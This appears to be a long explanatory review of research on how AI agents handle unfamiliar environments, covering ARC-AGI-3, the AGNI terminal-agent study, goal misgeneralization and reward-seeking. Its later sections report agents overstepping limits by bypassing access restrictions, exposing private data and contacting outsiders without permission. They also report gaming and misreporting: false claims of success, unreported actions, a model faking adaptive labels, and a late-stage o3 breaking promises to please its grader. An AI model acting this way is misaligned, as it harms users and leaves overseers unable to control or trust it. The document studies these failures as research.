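Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he felt vindicated and called the system impressive, but said that outsiders did not know how robust the ability was, which he considered the key question.

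One reason for doubt is that hiding the games prevents a model from memorizing solutions but not from training on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with the two earlier versions of its benchmark, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's private code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. If a company had trained its model on thousands of generated wordless grid games, ARC-AGI-3 would be far less novel for the model than for a human test-taker. The scores can't rule out such training, but hiding the games does rule out the simplest explanation for them, that Astra had already seen the answers.

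### The harness or the model

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers found two causes in the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

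OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its products, one that retains reasoning and one that summarizes old material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI concluded that such a test always measures the harness and its settings along with the model, and that comparisons should use the settings people use in practice.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. It had another reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on other games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. A harness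 can contain a person's solution to a particular kind of puzzle, and the score then largely reflects that person's work.

In September, the foundation decided to report both kinds of result, because the standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it.

With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference that better memory can't explain. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public set. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts the higher of Astra's two scores because of the gap between them, but its headline goes too far. It would be just as misleading to compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and credit the whole rise to the model.

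Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort switched off, compared with 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort. Using the adapter also seems to make the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. Unlike a harness tuned to the games, the adapter contains no hints about them.

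Scores on the public games deserve much less weight. To show this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves and plan with it. They reached 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, after rerunning the games that went badly and keeping the better score. NVIDIA's 100% was also on the public set. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, warns that a near-perfect result there shows only that the public set is exhausted as a test, since the model is newer than the games. These systems may well be good at unfamiliar games, but testing that requires hidden games.

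### A game that models did not learn with practice

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes. Many real tasks take much longer to master, and people get better at them with practice. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests whether language models do too, using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Here the models did get instructions, including the rulebook, a list of all the cards and a map. They played the same opening part, which takes people two to four hours, up to 30 times. Epoch AI told them to maximize their score in the last fifth of these playthroughs and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes.

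GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely improved from the first game to the last. They probably started better than most beginners would. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier because of better first attempts rather than faster learning. All three models completed far fewer objectives than one experienced player, who completed 20 out of 21.

The models' main tactical weakness was taking too much fatigue, which works like damage in other games. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 points per round, which allowed about 15 rounds a day. Random play took 3.5 points per round, which allowed about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and played fewer than eight rounds a day, and they didn't learn to avoid fatigue over 30 games.

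They also explored very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the strongest deck may score twice as much as the weakest. A sensible player with 24 practice games would try many of the 32 basic deck types. Each of the models used a single deck type in at least half of its practice games, and one used no other type. The older models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Too little exploration had also kept one of Balloch's agents from finding the shortcut across the lava.

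With a strategy guide by an experienced player, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that they had trouble using good strategies as well as discovering them. Epoch AI has since added a note that a guide with more specific step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the trouble was turning general advice into moves.

These results come from an earlier generation of models than Astra, so they don't necessarily conflict with Astra's. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Earthborne Rangers test is therefore good evidence that models' first attempts can improve for a year without any improvement in learning from practice, but it is no evidence about whether Astra or Fable 5.2 would learn. Epoch AI also used a simple harness, although a few informal trials with coding tools didn't produce significantly better play.

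### Conduct that the games do not test

Success in ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems must break down in unfamiliar surroundings. It also makes that claim less reassuring as a limit on AI, because a system that can work out an unfamiliar environment in a few dozen moves won't be stopped by unfamiliarity. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Ordinary work is still harder for the same models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

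Skill at these games doesn't show that a model will act well in most workplaces, where mistakes can do more harm. In a game, pressing an unknown button to see what it does is the right way to start, since the worst outcome is a lost level. In an unfamiliar payment system, the same habit could send somebody's money to the wrong account. The games also award no points to a model for recognizing that it doesn't understand the situation and stopping to ask.

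The games also correct a player who has the wrong goal, because a level ends only when the player does what the designers intended. A robot lawnmower that cuts down seedlings and reports that the lawn is finished gets no such correction. However, the score rewards any route to the end of the level. In case an AI system finds an exploit and finishes in 2 actions where people need 20, the foundation limited how much extra credit the system can earn, so that one level wouldn't distort the average, but the exploit still earns a full score.

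A test of conduct needs a limit that the model could break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. ARC Prize also saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the closed environment where it ran its code. Astra was the better player and also behaved better in these tests, but nobody could have predicted its behavior from its score in the games.

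## Software agents when a familiar environment has changed

Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, most software agents have many habits to unlearn. In training, they have seen huge numbers of computers set up in the usual way, so they tend to assume that a folder will accept new files and that a common command will do what it normally does. Task instructions seldom cover such details, and an agent discovers that an assumption is false only when something goes wrong.

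Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how well agents cope when a familiar environment changes. They tested terminal agents, which are language models that type commands into a computer and read the output. The agent gets a task, such as counting the error messages in a set of log files, and a test program checks the result. In the changed version of the task, one thing about the computer is different and nobody tells the agent.

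### Breaking one assumption

Random changes would make a poor test because many would not affect the agent and others would make the task impossible. The researchers' pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), therefore starts with successful runs and looks for something they depended on.

Suppose the agent has to save a report in the folder /workspace. The successful run wrote the file there directly, which worked only because the folder was writable. AGNI makes the folder read-only and leaves the instructions and the test program unchanged. The old commands now fail, but an agent can still finish the task by restoring write access first.

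The pipeline works as follows, with GPT-5.5 in every role that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if no attempt succeeds.
2. The model reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These may concern what the agent will find, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how commands behave.
3. It proposes changes that would each break an assumption, then builds a changed environment and writes a new reference solution for it.
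4. The software runs both reference solutions in the changed environment. The new one has to pass, which shows that the task is still solvable, and the old one has to fail, which shows that the change matters.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and AGNI rejects the task if any attempt tries to cheat the test program.

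This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks for testing, drawn from three existing collections, and another 4,000 pairs for training. The method applies Boult and colleagues' idea that novelty depends on the agent and its task. The assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, but other models mostly shared them. All seven models in the study used the changed part of the environment in at least 90% of their runs, and very few runs succeeded without using it.

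### The cost of a change

Singh and colleagues compare three success rates: on the original task, on the changed task, and on the changed task when the instructions disclose the change without suggesting what to do about it. The first minus the second is the adaptation gap, as in the Monopoly tests. The third allows two more measures:

disclosure gain = disclosed success − changed success

recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

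On the largest test set, which has 140 pairs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 32.6 percentage points. Across the seven models, disclosing the change closed an average of 71.7% of the gap, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. If GPT-5.4-mini matched that average, disclosure would raise its success rate by about 23 points, to about 85%. Even with full knowledge of the change, it would still score about 9 points lower than on the original tasks.

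The table gives results for the same 140 pairs. The last column divides changed success by original success.

| Model | Original | Changed | Adaptation gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
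| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 63% |

On the other two test sets, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The four best models on the original tasks were also the four best on the changed ones, so ordinary skill helps, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a model adapts. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones.

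More reasoning between commands helped some models. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

The 30.7-point average, like the gap in Monopoly, comes from changes selected for their effect, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Singh and colleagues say their results cover single changes in fairly simple tasks and don't establish how agents would cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended deployment. All seven models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

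They also warn that using a model to write and judge the tasks may introduce biases that their checks can't fully remove. One likely bias is that the set excludes changed tasks that only Kimi could solve, because a changed task was kept only if GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once. GPT-5.5 also judged realism, and rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. That is somewhat reassuring, but ratings from system administrators would be stronger evidence.

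### Recognizing, diagnosing and revising

The large benefit of disclosure suggests that the agents may simply have failed to notice the changes. To check this, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on changed tasks. An agent has recognized a change when it treats some evidence of it as unexpected. It has diagnosed the change when it identifies what is different well enough to respond. It has revised its strategy when a new method removes the obstacle or gets around it. With the read-only folder, the agent would first find it odd that the file didn't save, then work out that the folder is read-only, and then restore write access.

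| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok and GPT-5.5 recognized changes about equally often, but Grok's revision rate was 33 points below its recognition rate, while GPT-5.5's was only 3 points below. Disclosing a change probably helps as much as it does because the agent learns what changed as well as that something changed.

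Grok repeated a failed approach, or a trivial variation of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, its next step was another repeat 45% of the time. Grok solved the task 64% of the time when it revised its strategy after diagnosing the problem, and 20% of the time when it revised without a diagnosis. Some of that difference may arise because some changes to the environment are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

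The judge relies partly on the reasoning an agent writes down, which weakens the comparison. Grok ran without extended reasoning, so it may have made some diagnoses that it never stated. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and adapted well, and repeated commands are visible whatever the agent writes.

Changes that produce no error message are the hardest to notice. In one task, the agent has to count the log lines that contain ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and then concluded that the words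 weren't there.

In another task, GPT-OSS-120B had to create exactly three files but made four because the input now contained a repeated header line. It noticed the extra file but guessed the wrong cause, tried to delete a file under the wrong name, saw that there were still four, and declared the task complete. The false report made the failure worse. An agent that has to carry on after meeting an unfamiliar input must find out what changed, whereas an image classifier has done most of its job once it flags the input.

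### Useful information that agents ignore

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when no error interrupts their plan but something unexpected and useful turns up. They placed a complete solution to the task in the environment, either as a file in the working folder or as a documented command. They recorded how often the solution appeared on the agent's screen and how often the agent opened, ran or called it.

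| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that showed the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | Real software bugs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Errands in simulated apps | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models. In AppWorld, the help text stated that the command would return the complete solution. This text appeared in 97.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, but the model called the command in only 0.5%. In a version of the SWE-Bench test, the filename identified the file as the solution and included an instruction to read it first, but the model used the file in only 7% of runs.

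The agents' reasoning gives little sign that they ignored the solution because they thought using it would be cheating or suspected a trap. Engländer and colleagues used another model to review the reasoning from the runs in which agents ignored the solution. It found no suspicion of a trap in any of these runs, and a stated preference for solving the task unaided in at most 5% of them. Mostly the reasoning didn't mention the solution, or listed it among other things and moved on. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since training could give a model a habit of leaving answer keys alone that never appears in its reasoning. Ignoring an unexplained script can also be sensible on a real company's computer.

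Prompts made a large difference, which suggests that the agents could use the information but usually didn't consider it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when the experimenters interrupted it as soon as it found the solution and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant. When the original instructions told it to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs.

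More reasoning also helped on two of the benchmarks, but giving the agent a file-editing tool made it less likely to use the solution. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with such a tool goes straight into a practised routine. The tool still raised overall success, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have no reason to notice that the agent was using the solution less often. Instructing the agent to investigate every file increased both its use of the solution and its overall success, which rose from 40.0% to 44.5% on the unmodified Terminal-Bench.

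*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that agents like these only vary their guesses, and reserves the word "curious" for systems that keep a model of their surroundings, improve it as they go and use it to choose what to do next. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this in ARC-AGI-3 when it wrote programs to predict each game, so the criticism may fit the older models better. Engländer and colleagues tested only three model families, and none was among the strongest available.

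### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to adapt better. Their main method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task many times and strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that went better than average. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The results below are again for the 140 pairs, none of which appeared in training.

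| Training | Original | Changed | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| As above, and naming each command's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Ordinary GRPO training raised the model's success rates in both the original and changed environments but widened the gap between them. This is partly arithmetic, because the untrained model solved only 36.3% of the original tasks and so couldn't lose more than 36.3 points. When the environment changed, the model kept about 20% of its success rate both before training and after GRPO, and 38% after ECHO. GRPO therefore made the model better at the tasks without making it less dependent on familiar conditions.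 ECHO reduced that dependence somewhat, even though the ECHO-trained model's gap in points was larger than the untrained model's.

Training on both the original and changed versions of each task worked better. The model kept about half of its success when the environment changed, and it also did slightly better on the original tasks. Requiring the model to state before each command whether its purpose was to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify raised the share it kept to 59% (last row of the table).

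The researchers then tried rewarding these stated purposes directly, which mostly didn't help. One reward gave credit when the model labelled a failure as needing diagnosis or revision and then tried a new fix. The model went on to use such a label after 88.2% of its failures, up from 31.5%. But its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The model had learned to look as if it was adapting, which suggests that careful-sounding reasoning is not a reliable way to judge an agent.

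The gains also carried over only weakly to harder tasks. On a second test set, training on both versions gave a 5.0% success rate on changed tasks, compared with 2.7% for ordinary GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern to the small one, but the researchers could not try larger models because of computing costs. AGNI made the changes for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make.

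Engländer and colleagues had less success. They tried training on examples of curious first moves, on tasks where files disappeared and came back, and on runs with misleading steps from which the agent had to recover. None of these made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. One possible reason is that the model imitated examples instead of learning from its own results. Another is that an agent can often succeed without the useful file, whereas it can't succeed if it ignores a read-only folder. Balloch's agents similarly went on scoring normally while they avoided lava that had become safe.

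### Workarounds after ordinary errors

AGNI's success rates show whether an agent finished the task, but give little information about what it did along the way. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated everyday errors, such as a missing or locked file or a "page not found" message, without attacking the agents or trying to trick them.

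In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took at least one unsafe action that the researchers rated as medium or high severity. Agents searched far beyond the task, got round access restrictions, exposed private information, tried to contact outsiders without permission, or claimed success they hadn't achieved. They left about half of these actions out of their final reports to the user. The 406 successful runs without errors included only one such action, rated medium severity.

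The 65% includes runs in the medium category, which covers behaviour such as an overly broad search of public websites that many people would consider a nuisance rather than a danger. A language model graded the runs, and its labels for the type of behaviour matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time. A second model checked 150 of the flagged runs and classified 82% of them as containing unsafe behaviour. If the other 18% were all mistakes, and the same share of all flagged runs were mistakes too, more than half of the runs with errors would still contain unsafe behaviour.

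Some of the consequences were real. During an early trial, an agent that had only been asked to open a text file on a researcher's website couldn't find it, so it searched the researcher's other public files. It read one containing a well-known set of dangerous requests for testing AI safety, which got the experimenters' OpenAI account blocked and reported. The matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

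The agents in these runs were improvising, often competently, but some of the qualities that help in AGNI's tasks can make unsafe behaviour worse. In Singh and colleagues' study, models that adapted well took more extra steps on changed tasks than models that adapted badly. In Jha and colleagues' study, runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than runs without it. A limit on steps would therefore cut off good recoveries along with bad ones. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that such a limit made the agents much less useful.

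Among the OpenAI models tested, five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour were more common in larger or newer models. Most of these models had few runs, so the trend is tentative. More reasoning effort did not reduce unsafe behaviour. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved unsafely in 53 of 80 runs but was more open about it, leaving 32% of its unsafe actions unreported. In OpenAI's later test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target, which suggests that more capable models do not necessarily behave less safely, at least in that setting.

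*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding assistants. When they failed to fix a bug, they made unauthorized changes in 155 cases and misled the user in 76, instead of stopping. These are counts of failures, so they don't show how often the assistants fail this way. Most reports of incidents outside the laboratory have the same limitation.

The two main studies use different standards for a good response. In AGNI, the task can always be finished, and restoring write access to a read-only folder counts as a successful adaptation. In several of Jha and colleagues' scenarios, the file didn't exist or was off limits, so the right response was to stop and tell the user, and changing the permissions on a protected file counted as unsafe. A folder might be read-only because of a faulty update or because an administrator locked it on purpose, and the error message can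 be identical in both cases. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether their training made agents more willing to override restrictions. It may well have, because it rewarded agents for finishing the task and some of AGNI's changes are restrictions.

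## Experiments in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent uses its skills to pursue a goal other than the one its user gave it, unlike an agent that overrides a restriction to finish its assigned job. Researchers first deliberately demonstrated this in small video games, where they could make the intended goal and an unintended one coincide throughout training and then separate them.

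### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. A program generated the levels, which varied enough that the agent couldn't rely on memorized moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

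When the researchers moved the coin in the test levels, the agent was still good at avoiding enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed it less often, so the coin probably had some influence on its moves.

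The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it far less often in the tests, and doing so in more levels reduced the misses further. An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward in the 2% case, so a small penalty was apparently enough for training to produce agents that pursued the coin more reliably.

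The result was less encouraging in a second game, where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The mouse did better as this region grew, but kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

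In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not determine whether the goal was to reach yellow objects or lines, and someone who wanted it to reach lines would have called this a failure.

### Keys, shields and a needless question

In these games, pursuing the wrong goal earned full reward during training. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game shows that an agent can also learn a wrong goal that only roughly matches the right one. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using each one to open a chest, but only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key.

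The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, leaving a chest unopened.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where the agent collects apples and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also collect shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and got fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced play without monsters, and it behaved almost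 exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

One experiment used a language model and no reinforcement learning. Researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a conversation in which the computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer, 8, only after the user had replied.

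The prompt had told Gopher to give the result once it knew all the values. Its behaviour instead fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, as every example had shown. Gopher could still do the arithmetic and ask questions. The mistake is harmless, and the model is long out of date.

### How training lets the wrong goal through

Training adjusts a system according to its score. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the right" produced the same score on every training level, so the score did not favor the first. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in image classifiers, but here the competing rules describe the agent's goal.

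When the score doesn't distinguish between two goals, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the substitute goal is often easier to learn. Running to the right doesn't require the agent to recognize a coin. Keys turn up more often than opened chests, so an agent that collects keys gets more frequent signs of progress. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

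It is hard to predict which goal an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues' agent mostly followed colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most influential shape and black the least influential colour.

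The wrong goal does no visible harm until the agent is in a new situation where the right goal would require different actions. The researchers created that situation by moving the coin or adding keys, but an agent can also create it. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always earned it more points. Once it was good, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent drove them extinct.

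Pursuing the wrong goal competently also requires skill. If the training levels are too similar, an agent may just memorize a sequence of moves and get stuck elsewhere, which is a failure of capability. The levels have to vary enough for the agent to become competent, but the same behavior must still achieve both goals. CoinRun's many layouts met both conditions because they varied everything except where the coin was.

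### A goal or only a misleading cue

One might object that the coin agent has no goal at all. It learned to press "right" in response to certain pictures, and that cue became unreliable. On this view, the agent failed in the same way as the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks, and the word "goal" makes the failure sound more dramatic without helping to explain it.

Shah and colleagues' definition avoids part of this dispute because it does not require a system to represent a goal internally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats a motivation as a summary of behaviour that helps predict what a system will do. Even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" counts as one. Attributing a motivation in this sense is therefore a prediction about behaviour, which experiments can test.

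The two readings predict different behaviour. An agent that is pursuing a goal should find another way when its usual route is blocked, and stop once it has reached the goal. An agent that only responds to a cue will probably stall or carry on regardless.

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the coin agent by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stayed there, but this one went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. This rules out the wall as its goal and fits the modest description "moves right", which is close to the objection's claim.

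The agent's training used two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and in 950 images a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it would be odd to say that the whole system had a single goal.

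The maze agent is a better candidate for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The route to the upper right corner differed in every maze and often led away from the corner at first, so a habit of moving up and right would not have been enough to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test. It asks which of two descriptions makes a path through a grid more probable:

- The agent description supposes that the path heads for some square, with occasional random moves.
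- The device description supposes a fixed table of reactions to whatever is directly ahead, such as "turn left at a wall".

The test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that paths to the wrong square came from an agent, compared with about 7% for paths from a system that had lost its way. But the researchers constructed these paths to illustrate the different failures, and the calculation becomes impractical in large environments. The test therefore shows that the distinction between these failures can be made precise, but it does not show which one the coin agent exhibits.

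Brown and Young instead tested whether their agents chose consistently. They placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, many of which included a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes. If the choices were erratic, knowing some of them would not help to predict the rest. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a rating, like a chess player's. The ratings correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

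This is good evidence that agents can behave coherently in situations their training never covered. It is weaker evidence that they have goals, because a network that simply reacts more strongly to some shapes than to others would also produce a consistent ranking.

A second complaint is that pursuit of a wrong goal often looks like plain failure in practice. The keys-and-chests agent that spent the rest of the game chasing the keys in its own inventory display would look stuck to anyone who didn't know it was pursuing keys. Behaviour can also fall between the intended goal and the wrong one, as it did when the shield-collecting agent still collected some apples.

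As in Angry Birds, the score alone can't show whether an agent has lost its skills or is competently pursuing the wrong goal, so observers have to look at where the agent goes and check whether it still has the skills for the intended task.

### Models that side with the grader

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, usually with an automated grader that scores their answers. During training, doing what the developers want and doing what the grader rewards mostly lead to the same answers, just as the coin and the right-hand wall were in the same place. A model whose goal is to do what the grader rewards is called a reward-seeker.

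Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two in models from OpenAI. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook pages about what graders and other parties prefer, and trained the models on them. They did this instead of describing a grader's preferences in the prompt, which a capable model may recognize as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

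In programming, the choice between single and double quotation marks around text can be purely a matter of style. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes. A second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy then uses single quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points means that the model's style follows the grader. If it followed the leadership, the difference would be negative.

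The opposing party is needed because of a problem in early trials. A model that learned only the grader's preference might adopt that preference on the assumption that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later stages sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, whether it was opposed by users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Preferences changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader.

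The next experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish the programming task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
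|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But it mostly kept its promise once it had learned that honesty was to its advantage. The same difference between early and late stages appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report to a regulator.

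This also bears on whether these systems only follow cues. A fixed habit, such as always using single quotes, can't explain why two copies of one model behave in opposite ways. The behaviour depended on information about the grader that the models had learned from documents and applied to a new task. In some cases the choice was explicit in the model's written reasoning. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late-stage model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers selected such examples, so the examples don't show how common this reasoning is.

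Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models whose training at Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on programming tests. For one style preference, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original version of the first model to 86 in the cheating version. In the second model it rose only from 2 to 15, consistent with Redwood's impression that this model was less inclined to cheat.

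Later models might also follow the grader more because they absorb documents better, or because they reason for longer and so have more chance to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend. Still, the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. All the evidence about change during training comes from one run, and most of the tasks were short. The run had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released version of o3.

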